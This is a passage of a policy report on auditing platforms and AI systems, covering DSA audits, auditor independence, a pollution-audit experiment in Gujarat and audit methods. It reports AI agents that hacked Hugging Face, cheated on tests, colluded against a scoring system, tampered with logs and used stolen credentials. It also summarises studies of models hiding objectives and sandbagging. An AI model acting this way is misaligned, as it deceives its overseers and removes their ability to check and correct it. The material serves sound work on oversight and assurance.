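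Accountants often multiply the three risks: that a breach occurs, that the platform's controls miss it, and that the auditor's tests miss it too. If an auditor thinks a breach is 50% likely and the controls would miss it 40% of the time, there is a 20% chance of a breach that the controls miss. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the auditor needs tests that miss such a breach at most a quarter of the time. The regulation doesn't say what overall risk is acceptable. It also sets only general requirements for evidence, which must be relevant, sufficient and reliable.

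#### One duty, several tests

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined how auditors tested three duties at four platforms in the first round of audits, published in late 2024. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
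| Show no profiled advertising to users who are minors with "reasonable certainty" | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in sorting minors from adults, without giving a method or figures | Took the user's stated age as reasonable certainty | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors |
| Do not target advertising by sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Noted that contracts made advertisers responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

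A 13-year-old who claims to be 20 would count as an adult under Meta's reading of "reasonable certainty", while YouTube's system might have identified the same child as a minor. Auditors gave both readings a positive conclusion. Even one firm, EY, tested the recommendation duty in two ways, and only the test it used for YouTube would have detected a setting that had no effect.

Solarova and colleagues also noticed that KPMG, which admitted the limits of its evidence, reached the less favourable conclusions, while confident claims with little visible support passed. They read only the public versions of the reports. The confidential versions may contain better evidence, but the public has to judge the opinions without it.

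#### Samples of 25

*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger et al., 2025) compares how the first-round auditors chose samples. EY typically tested 25 items when there were more than 250, and at least 15 more if it found an exception. Deloitte mentioned using mathematical models to set sample sizes but didn't say which. KPMG linked sample size to the risk of the control it was testing and gave less detail than EY.

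Because EY disclosed its sample size, readers can work out what the sample can detect. If a platform mishandles 5% of cases, the chance that 25 random cases include none of the mishandled ones is 0.95 to the power of 25, or about 28%, slightly more than the one-quarter limit in the example above. If the platform mishandles 2%, the chance rises to 60%. A sample of 25 might be ample for checking whether a procedure exists but poor for finding a fault that affects one user in fifty. The regulation requires auditors to justify their sample sizes, but not to say how common a fault the sample could miss.

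#### Who gets a negative opinion

The DSA's broadest duties require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process. Three reports, for example, advised the platform to adopt a clearer policy on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. To say that a particular feature should have had one, the auditor would have had to decide what counts as a "critical impact", which has no settled benchmark. In effect, platforms set much of the standard themselves. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (DSA Observatory, 2025) likewise found that platforms had defined some of the compliance benchmarks used in the reports.

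EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the 19 audits. They belong to an industry group that advised auditors to withhold many opinions on duties the Commission was already investigating, because the Commission might have evidence the auditors hadn't seen. Four platforms received no opinion on systemic risk for this reason.

The audits of X, formerly Twitter, show how much depends on the auditor. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, isn't on Albert's list of the group's members and ignored the advice. FTI gave X negative opinions on systemic risk, partly because X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendation and advertising systems affected that risk. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired BDO, a member of the group, for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

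The Commission had opened its case in December 2023, before either report, so the reason for caution was the same in both rounds. The rules and the platform were also the same. The disappearance of the negative opinions therefore reflects the auditors, and readers can't infer from it whether X improved. A stricter regulation could have specified whether an open investigation excuses an auditor from giving an opinion.

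Audit opinions in later rounds have been less uniformly favourable. KPMG, which itself performs these audits, reviewed second-round reports on 23 services in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) and found that content moderation duties drew the most negative opinions. In the 2026 round, which is not yet fully published, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. According to Scott and Jahangir's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026), FTI rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing to verify ages across the whole site.

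They also found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with the guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, which the companies hadn't done in the previous round. This is modest evidence that a public benchmark changes what companies report. Finding out whether it makes auditors' opinions more consistent will take a comparison like Solarova and colleagues' on the newer reports.

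### Criteria that auditors can apply alike

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) proposes the "criterion audit", in which an independent outsider determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. Each criterion must be a "verifiable or observable" condition on which the auditor can form an unambiguous opinion from evidence the audit can obtain. "Reasonable certainty" in the DSA fails this test, as do "address" and "sufficient" in ASB 018.

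A criterion audit also needs public criteria, trained and accredited auditors, and results that are at least partly published. The auditor can test the system directly or check tests that the auditee has run. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that checking the auditee's tests is cheaper for large audits but gives less protection against rubber-stamping. They developed the framework partly by doing bias audits under New York's law, so they know the practical problems and have a professional stake in such audits.

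Unambiguous criteria can still be bad. New York's impact ratio, for example, is easy to observe but doesn't cover age. Precise procedures can also contain mistakes that are easy to miss. Solarova and colleagues suggest that auditors run simulated accounts of teenagers and young adults for, say, 20 days and count the personalised advertisements each group sees. If the teenagers don't see significantly fewer, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors. But with only a few accounts, even a large difference might not be statistically significant, so the auditor could condemn a platform that was obeying the law. The rule needs to set a minimum number of accounts to be fair.

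*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader approach, prototyped at Carnegie Mellon University, in which outside assessors examine how an organisation built and uses a system as well as the results. They use a chart of who is responsible for what, a set of interview questions, a grading table and a report template. The grading table has four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", for each stage of a system's life.

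The team tried it on a document-tagging tool that a large company had stopped using and on a tool for allocating housing assistance that a public agency was still testing. Interviews with 11 people revealed problems at both organizations. Managers at the company had pushed for an AI project despite little evidence that it was feasible, and nobody had properly consulted the intended users. At the agency, a staff member wanted to know how the model affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out.

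Six experts who saw a short presentation of the framework mostly thought it was usable. Some expected different assessors to reach different judgments, and they seem to be right, because the framework's table grades a system "basic" if it fits "some" existing best practices and "intermediate" if it fits "most". The trials didn't measure whether two assessors would agree. The team also collected no data on the systems' performance, so half of what the table grades is still untested.

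The final report's lowest grade is for inadequate access, and it is separate from the grade for failing to meet baseline expectations. This feature is worth copying because an assessor who can't get the evidence has to say so in the headline result and can't pass the system with a caveat on a later page.

### Rewriting a clause for the résumé screener

A drafter who followed ASB 018's style might write this for the screener:

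> The auditor shall address the screener's fairness to different groups, using sufficient data, and shall consider the effect of missing information.

An auditor could comply by calculating impact ratios for one job in one month and adding a paragraph that regrets the gaps in the data. A checkable version is longer:

1. Before the audit, the employer shall publish the version of the screener, the jobs it is used for, and the lowest impact ratio it will accept, with a reason for that number.
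2. The auditor shall obtain from the employer's logs every application that this version assessed for those jobs in the previous 12 months.
3. For each job and each group listed in this standard, the auditor shall calculate the selection rate and impact ratio from the screener's actual selections. The auditor shall also count the applicants whose group is unknown, and how many of them the screener selected.
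4. The auditor shall calculate the lowest and highest impact ratios that the unknown applicants could produce. If both reach the published limit, the result is "met". If both fall below it, the result is "not met". Otherwise it is "not determined".
5. The employer shall publish the result and stop using the screener for any job with a result of "not met" until a later audit finds that it meets the limit.

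Suppose the employer uses the screener for one job and publishes a limit of 0.8. If every applicant's group is known, group B's ratio of 0.73 is below the limit, so the result is "not met". If the screener also assessed 20 people whose group is unknown and selected six of them, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.88, so the result is "not determined". A second auditor with the same logs should reach the same result in both cases.

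The employer could still publish a limit of 0.6 and pass, even with the 20 unknown applicants. The clause only makes that choice and the reason for it visible. A regulator who disliked the result could replace the employer's limit with its own and leave the other steps unchanged. Small groups need a further rule, because one more or one fewer selection can move their ratio across almost any limit.

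## What interviews, surveys and field experiments show about choosing auditors

Any auditor who can do the work and is willing to report what it shows should get the same result under the rewritten clause for the résumé screener. Interviews and surveys deal mostly with whether auditors can do the work. The best evidence on whether they report honestly comes from an experiment on factory pollution in India.

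### What auditors say about their own field

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022) listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved algorithmic audits. They interviewed leaders in the field and sent a survey to contacts at all 189. Of the 152 people who replied, 90 were in the United States, and only 56 had taken part in an audit.

7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. They also disagreed about what an audit must examine. Among all respondents, 74% rejected the idea that a bias audit can look only at a system's outcomes and ignore its code and method. The share was lower among internal auditors (33%) and auditors with no contract with the auditee (38%), though each of those groups had only about a dozen members.

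Of 13 possible regulations, respondents ranked a law requiring audits first and formal accreditation of auditors near the bottom. They may have ranked accreditation low because it seemed premature, not because they opposed it, since hardly any law required an audit in 2022. The researchers still recommended formally evaluating auditors, and possibly accrediting them.

Without credentials to judge by, respondents seem to have judged auditors by their published work. Every auditor whom several respondents named as "best in class" had published at least one audit. Most clients can't choose an auditor this way, because few auditors publish. When the survey asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, only four linked to any results, and several said that client confidentiality prevented them from doing so.

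New York's law required audits from July 2023 but set no qualifications for auditors. *Auditing Work* (2024), by Lara Groves and co-authors, studied the people working under the law. It found restricted access to data and differing views on who counts as a legitimate auditor, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites the same study as counting only 19 published audits in the law's first six months, so a rule requiring long experience of such audits would have excluded almost everyone.

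The most detailed account of what auditors need to know is *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, July 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy & Technology. The researchers interviewed 15 people who work in AI auditing, model evaluation, technical standards or auditor training. The interviewees broadly agreed that auditing requires knowledge of three areas: data science and statistics, law and policy, and risk management. They thought it unlikely that one person would know all three in depth, and preferred teams of specialists to generalists.

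A team also needs people who can explain their work to each other. A lawyer may know that a hiring tool must not put one group at an unjustified disadvantage, but someone has to turn that rule into a calculation and then tell the lawyer what the result does and doesn't show.

Skills may not transfer between kinds of system either. One interviewee described the methods for evaluating autonomous AI agents as "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. An auditor with years of experience auditing hiring tools could be a beginner at auditing agents, so a standard that requires a "qualified AI auditor" should specify which kinds of system the qualification covers.

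Fifteen interviews can't show how common these opinions are. Some interviewees also had a stake in the answers, and several suggested their own organisations when asked who should set standards or certify auditors.

### Routes to qualification

An auditor can currently claim to be qualified in four ways, and each leaves a client with a different uncertainty.

| Route | Who checks, and what | What the client still doesn't know |
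|---|---|---|
| Personal certificate | A training body tests what a person knows | Whether the person can audit this kind of system |
| Accreditation | An official body assesses a firm's competence and impartiality | Whether the firm did a particular audit well |
| State registration | An agency records what the auditor declares | Whether the auditor is competent |
| Team competence | The firm matches its staff's skills to the audit | Whether the firm judged its own staff fairly |

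BABL AI and ForHumanity already train and certify individual AI auditors under their own programmes, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals offers a certificate in AI governance. But one interviewee in *Going pro?*, who had a stake in certification, said that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real capability, and that it is hard to know which. Experienced auditors may not bother to get a certificate, in which case having one could mark an auditor as a newcomer.

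Groves and colleagues also worry that an auditor with a general certificate might take it as proof of expertise in finance or healthcare and approve a system that is dangerous in that field. They recommend dividing certificates into separate tracks, so that an auditor could qualify in hiring tools without claiming to understand medical ones. The tracks would need regular revision, because a certificate reflects what its designers thought important at the time.

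Accreditation has more authority because an official body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, backs it. It also depends on agreement about what a competent firm can do, which the interviewees had not reached.

Team competence has the most support in the interviews and is also the easiest to claim. A client could check the claim if the audit report named the team members and listed which parts of the work each of them did.

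### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds to a certificate

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets the rules for bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) notes that the standard regulates the impartiality of these bodies. It finds that the standard does not address whether the auditor relies on the same AI technology as the auditee, or whether anyone could have altered the evidence.

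If the screener's vendor has a certificate from a body that meets ISO/IEC 42006, a buyer has better reason to believe that the certificate didn't come from a consultant friendly to the vendor. But it covers only the vendor's procedures, not the screener itself.

It may not reveal much about those procedures either. Interviewees complained that ISO/IEC 42001 often requires only that a process exist. One auditor said that a company could meet some criteria "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". An impartial certifier would have to pass a company that did either.

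### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors' reports in the Indian state of Gujarat were widely false, even though the state had certified auditors, rules against long relationships with clients, and penalties for false reports.

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons to measure air and water pollution. The safeguards were strict on paper. Each audit team had four members with relevant degrees, and the state regulator recertified the team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

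Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system and left the rest, the control group, under the old one. The new system made four changes:

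1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements without warning, typically within two weeks. The researchers called these repeats back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

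Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at some control plants without telling the auditors beforehand. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with a second team's measurements under each system.

In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks showed that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where readings pass without looking suspiciously good, but only 19% of plants belonged there.

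The researchers' estimates for all pollutants together imply the following figures.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Gap, meaning readings falsely reported as compliant | 28.8% | 5.4% |

The new system thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't eliminate them. For airborne particles, auditors still reported readings in the narrow band below the limit for 39% of plants, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

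Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. The same firm, with the same staff, equipment and certificates, reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most reason to fear an accurate report.

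The pollution result is less robust than the reporting result because a few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to 0.14 or 0.11, depending on the cap.

### Which of the four changes worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of the individual changes, because every plant under the new system got all of them. The researchers would have needed more groups, such as one with randomly assigned auditors but no back-checks, and 473 plants were too few for that.

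They also had reason to expect the parts to depend on each other. If an auditor gets a higher fee but nobody checks the readings, a plant can still bribe the auditor for a favourable report. Checks have little effect while plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. An auditor assigned at random for a fee below the cost of the work has good reason to skip measurements.

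There are some hints about the effects of individual parts of the new system. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, exactly when pay for accuracy began. But all the auditors under the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so another change that season could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at control plants after a back-check at another control plant they audited.

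The extra income alone probably did little, since audit firms that earned it at some plants kept underreporting at others. The experiment is therefore good support for a standard that adopts the whole package, but much weaker support for one that adopts only the cheapest part.

### How far the result carries over to AI

The researchers warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Their relevance to AI depends largely on whether a second auditor can repeat the first one's measurement.

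Repeating an audit is easier for the résumé screener than for the factories in Gujarat, because a factory's emissions change between visits, while last year's selections can be rechecked if the employer has kept the logs. A regulator could recalculate one audit in five. An auditor who falsified ten reports would then have an 11% chance (0.8 to the power of 10) of escaping every check.

A frontier developer's safety framework contains few such measurements. If two auditors disagree about whether a cyberattack test was adequate, the second isn't necessarily right. Paying the first auditor for agreeing with the second could teach both to give the conventional answer. Back-checks would still work for the factual parts of the audit, such as whether the developer ran a test it promised to run.

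The consequences of a bad report matter too. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty. New York's law sets no penalty for a low impact ratio, so an honest audit there would put less pressure on an employer than honest audits put on the plants.

Random assignment also requires enough audit firms to choose from. Gujarat had 42 in the trial's first year, and most of the plants made textiles. If only three or four firms were able to audit a frontier developer, choosing among them at random would remove some of the developer's influence, but every firm would know that it might soon be bidding for other work from that developer.

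Despite these differences, the control group gives reason to doubt that an AI law can rely on auditors' credentials. Gujarat's auditors had degrees and certificates and were subject to compulsory rotation, but the clients who chose and paid them still got the reports they wanted.

### Proposals for auditors of frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes several safeguards for audits of the most capable AI systems. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait through a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but its main recommendations don't settle on one.

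Judged against the Gujarat experiment, some of these measures are more useful than others. Disclosure tells readers about a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Standard terms could prevent a developer from negotiating to exclude an awkward question, but the developer could still choose the auditor reputed to be the most lenient. Changing who pays and who chooses the auditor would address the problem more directly, but this is the least developed part of the proposal.

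Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees US financial auditors, with power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could repeat a sample of auditors' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Several contributors belong to organisations that test frontier models, including METR and Apollo Research. These organisations would gain from a larger market for audits, but they would also have to follow the rules.

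### When the auditor and the auditee miss the same faults

The AI an auditor uses can spoil an audit, as can financial or employment ties to the auditee. Auditors increasingly use AI to read logs and test systems, and it may have the same blind spots as the auditee's AI.

Suppose the screener runs on a language model that undervalues foreign degrees, and the auditor uses a second language model to check the rejected résumés for qualified people. If both models come from the same family, the second may well undervalue the same degrees and classify the rejections as sound.

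Ghanem and Al-Bander put this in terms of probability. Let the auditee miss a fault with probability *p*, and let the auditor miss it with the same probability. The correlation between their misses, *ρ*, is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two always miss the same faults. Then:

probability that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If the auditee and the auditor each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of faults get past both. At a correlation of 0.5, the formula adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.5%, for a total of 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faults, the auditee misses 100. An auditor whose misses are unrelated to the auditee's catches 90 of those, while one whose misses are correlated catches only 45, although both auditors miss 10% of faults when tested alone.

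Hiring more auditors of the same kind doesn't help much. If the correlation between auditors' misses is *ρ*, then *n* auditors are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, nine auditors are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that above two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a measurement in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring generated text, not auditing, so the figure for audits could be quite different.

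Using different technology lowers the correlation but may not remove it, because some problems are hard for everyone, including human auditors. In an older experiment on software reliability, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions still failed together more often than they would have by chance.

#### A graded scale of independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every audit of an AI agent (a system that uses tools and acts with limited supervision) should publish three grades instead of just the word "independent".

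| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology shared with the auditee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its own operators | Same model, tools and safeguards | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, with some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the auditee pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records with an outside witness, so later changes are detectable |
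| 3 | An outsider whom a third party appoints and pays | No shared AI component | Records from protected hardware, which the provider can't fabricate undetected |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 0 if they run the auditee's model on the system's own account of what it did. An auditor who doesn't know which model the auditee uses can score at most 1 for technology.

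Genuine records can still be incomplete. For example, a signed log might leave out everyone who withdrew an application. The protocol therefore requires each important record to include a statement of which cases it covers, which it excludes and why.

The three grades are more useful than the overall one, because a buyer who looks only at the overall grade can choose the worse audit. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, an internal team with separate technology and secure records gets an overall grade of 1. In the worst case they considered, it finds and reports 51.6% of the faults that the auditee missed. An outside firm with a 2 on every scale finds and reports 45.8%.

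These percentages depend on values the researchers say they assumed, such as that an outside firm paid by the auditee reports 90% of the faults it finds. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors reported violations in 15.5% of readings when the true figure was 44.3%, so they reported about a third of the violations. This suggests that 90% could be far too high where clients choose their auditors, and that the calculations may understate how much it matters who controls the auditor. A third isn't an estimate for AI audits, though, because factories aren't AI agents and some of the Gujarat auditors probably never took the measurements.

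The full protocol would be excessive for a simple screener that scores applications and leaves the decision to a human. Ghanem and Al-Bander think a conventional audit is enough for such a system. But any auditor who uses one AI model to check another could at least name both models in the report.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how these ties can combine even when the investigators are capable and candid. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete cybersecurity tests. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises studying what the agents had done. This was an investigation rather than an audit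 because they had no criteria from a standard to apply.

OpenAI set many of the conditions of the investigation. It defined the period that the investigators would cover, according to one of them (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). It could also redact the report, although METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The investigators couldn't query the internal research model that was mainly responsible.

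OpenAI also supplied the computing for free. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* values it at about $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models. The credits weren't a fee, and nothing indicates that they depended on the findings. But few non-profits could easily spend that much on six days' work, so an investigator who hopes to examine the next incident has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. A disclosure rule that covered only cash would miss these credits.

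Greenblatt reports that the agents found a way to cheat on a whole set of tests within four hours, then worked together for days to trick the scoring system and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI's control of the setting evidently didn't stop the investigators from publishing damaging conclusions, but it could still have kept them from asking other questions.

The shared technology caused a problem when the investigators, who had too many transcripts to read in the time available, relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that this model had taken part in the incident, although the internal model was the primary driver.

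In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-looking description. The AI that summarised the case didn't make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. A second AI, which the investigators had asked to review the summary, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. The investigators corrected the account themselves and saw no specific evidence that either AI had understated the deception on purpose.

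This looks like a correlated error, since the second reader was lenient in the same way as the first. One example can't show how often this happens or whether another company's model would have done better. OpenAI might also have refused to let a competitor's model read its confidential transcripts.

On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, the investigation would probably score at best 2 for control, 0 or 1 for technology and 1 for evidence. The low scores reflect the tools and logs more than the people. A fund that bought computing for investigators, much as Gujarat's central pool paid its auditors, would remove one source of dependence without requiring new experts.

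### Whether strict rules would leave too few auditors

One objection to strict rules for AI auditors is that they would make auditors, who are already scarce, even scarcer. Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 companies in the UK offer AI assurance products or services, but only about 80 specialise in them. Small firms may struggle to employ a statistician, a lawyer and a risk specialist. The problem is worse for frontier models because the people who understand them best have often worked for the developers, and a long cooling-off period would exclude these people while their knowledge was most current.

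The objection is strongest against rules that demand years of experience or disqualify a whole firm because of one employee's past, and weak against rules that auditors can easily follow, such as disclosing any free computing they receive, not auditing their own work, or naming the model used for the analysis. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia, which would let small firms pool their specialists. Separate tracks would let newcomers start with simpler systems.

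A shortage of auditors may not have been the main constraint. The auditors who answered Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey in 2022 ranked unwilling clients and the cost of audits as their biggest barriers. Laws that require audits deal with clients' unwillingness, and can attract new auditors if the work pays.

In both years of the Gujarat trial, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it had places for, even though their work would be checked more closely. This was probably because the fee was nearly twice what they usually earned. Those auditors were already certified and in business, so the trial can't show how quickly a new profession would grow. It suggests that a standard that demands more of auditors should also raise their fee.

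A large supply of auditors isn't always a benefit, either. Under Gujarat's old system, plants could choose among dozens of firms, and competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements.

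## What controlled experiments show about test methods

An honest, well-paid auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion with a poor test. Researchers can check a test by planting a known flaw in a system and seeing whether auditors find it, or by running several tests on one system and comparing the verdicts. Verdicts on résumé screeners often change with the test, so if a standard doesn't specify which test to use, the result will depend partly on that choice.

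### How much access an auditor needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguished four main kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Example for the résumé screener |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and read outputs | Submit résumés and read the scores |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information | See how close the model came to answering "reject" |
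| White-box | Inspect and retrain the whole model | Look for internal activity that tracks an applicant's sex |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results | Read the employer's instructions to the model and its cut-off score |

They argue against relying on black-box access first because there are far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. The auditor has to guess which inputs matter, and a developer who learns the guesses can correct the answers to those inputs without fixing the underlying fault. A black-box auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If the screener deletes names before its model reads a résumé, an auditor who swaps names will find no effect, even if the model would react to the same information elsewhere in the text.

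*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access should be the required minimum because it gives the auditor evidence about the actual system, works on any type of model and carries less risk than stronger access. The two positions are compatible, since a minimum may not be enough, but the paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. Casper and colleagues suggest limiting the risk of leaks by letting auditors run any analysis they like on a model without being able to copy it.

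Both papers base their arguments on what each kind of access makes possible. Blind exercises, in which auditors search for a planted flaw, show what auditors actually achieve with that access.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), four human teams examined a language model trained to exploit its grading system and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the teams found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of a team's access from the effect of its skill.

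Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 unwanted behaviours, such as constant flattery, and not to admit it. The investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. An examination counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

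With ordinary chat, the AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best black-box tool, which used a helper model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%, and no white-box tool did as well. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models trained hardest against confessing. Some tools produced so many false leads that the investigator stopped asking useful questions. A skilled human might have used the same tools better, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model that newer ones have overtaken.

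Broader access doesn't guarantee that human auditors will succeed. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a single team tried to identify which of five models were hiding their abilities. It classified one model correctly at first, and two after it received broader access.

Ordinary prediction models, which are more like simple scoring tools, are easier to audit. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on records from a stroke trial and made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated risk for a subgroup of patients, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one made predicted risk jump abruptly at an arbitrary point, such as a certain age. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, using only the models' predictions.

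An AI auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the evidence amounts to 23 flaws found out of 24. A purpose-written script found all 24. However, the flaws were large. The one that made a model underestimate a subgroup's risk, for example, would lower an estimate of 50% to 27%. The AI's instructions also named the three kinds of problem to look for. Access to the internals of two unflawed neural networks barely improved the AI's description of them.

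False alarms were a bigger difficulty. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the reports that failed described real but small irregularities, while 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. The AI also listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of unflawed models. An auditor who uses such a tool needs to reproduce each problem before reporting it.

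These exercises support Casper and colleagues' demand that auditors disclose their access, because success varied greatly with the tools and the target. They don't show that an auditor of a résumé screener needs access to the model's internals. The case for outside-the-box access is stronger, because an auditor can't reproduce the screener's working conditions without seeing the employer's instructions and settings.

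### How a paired résumé test works

The paired test in Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) has five steps:

1. Collect real job advertisements. The researchers used 6,006.
2. Write pairs of applicant profiles that are identical except for the name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. With four pairs per advertisement, this gave 24,024 pairs.
3. Submit each profile separately with the same instructions, so that the model never sees the two together. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.
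4. Count the pairs in which only one applicant got a "yes".
5. Subtract one count from the other and divide by the total number of pairs.

GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. If names made no difference, the 1,396 disagreements should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

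(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so this result is very unlikely to be luck.

That model is now obsolete, and the other 13, all released in 2024 or later, showed either no clear racial gap or one favouring Black applicants by up to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap. An employer who switches models may therefore change the direction of the bias, and an audit done before the switch won't reveal this.

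A paired test can't replace the impact ratio. Suppose the screener rejects everyone with a gap in their employment history, and such gaps are more common in group B. Both copies of each résumé have the same employment history, so the screener treats them alike and passes the paired test. The impact ratio from real applications would show that the screener selects the two groups at different rates, but not why.

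### Bare prompts and realistic ones

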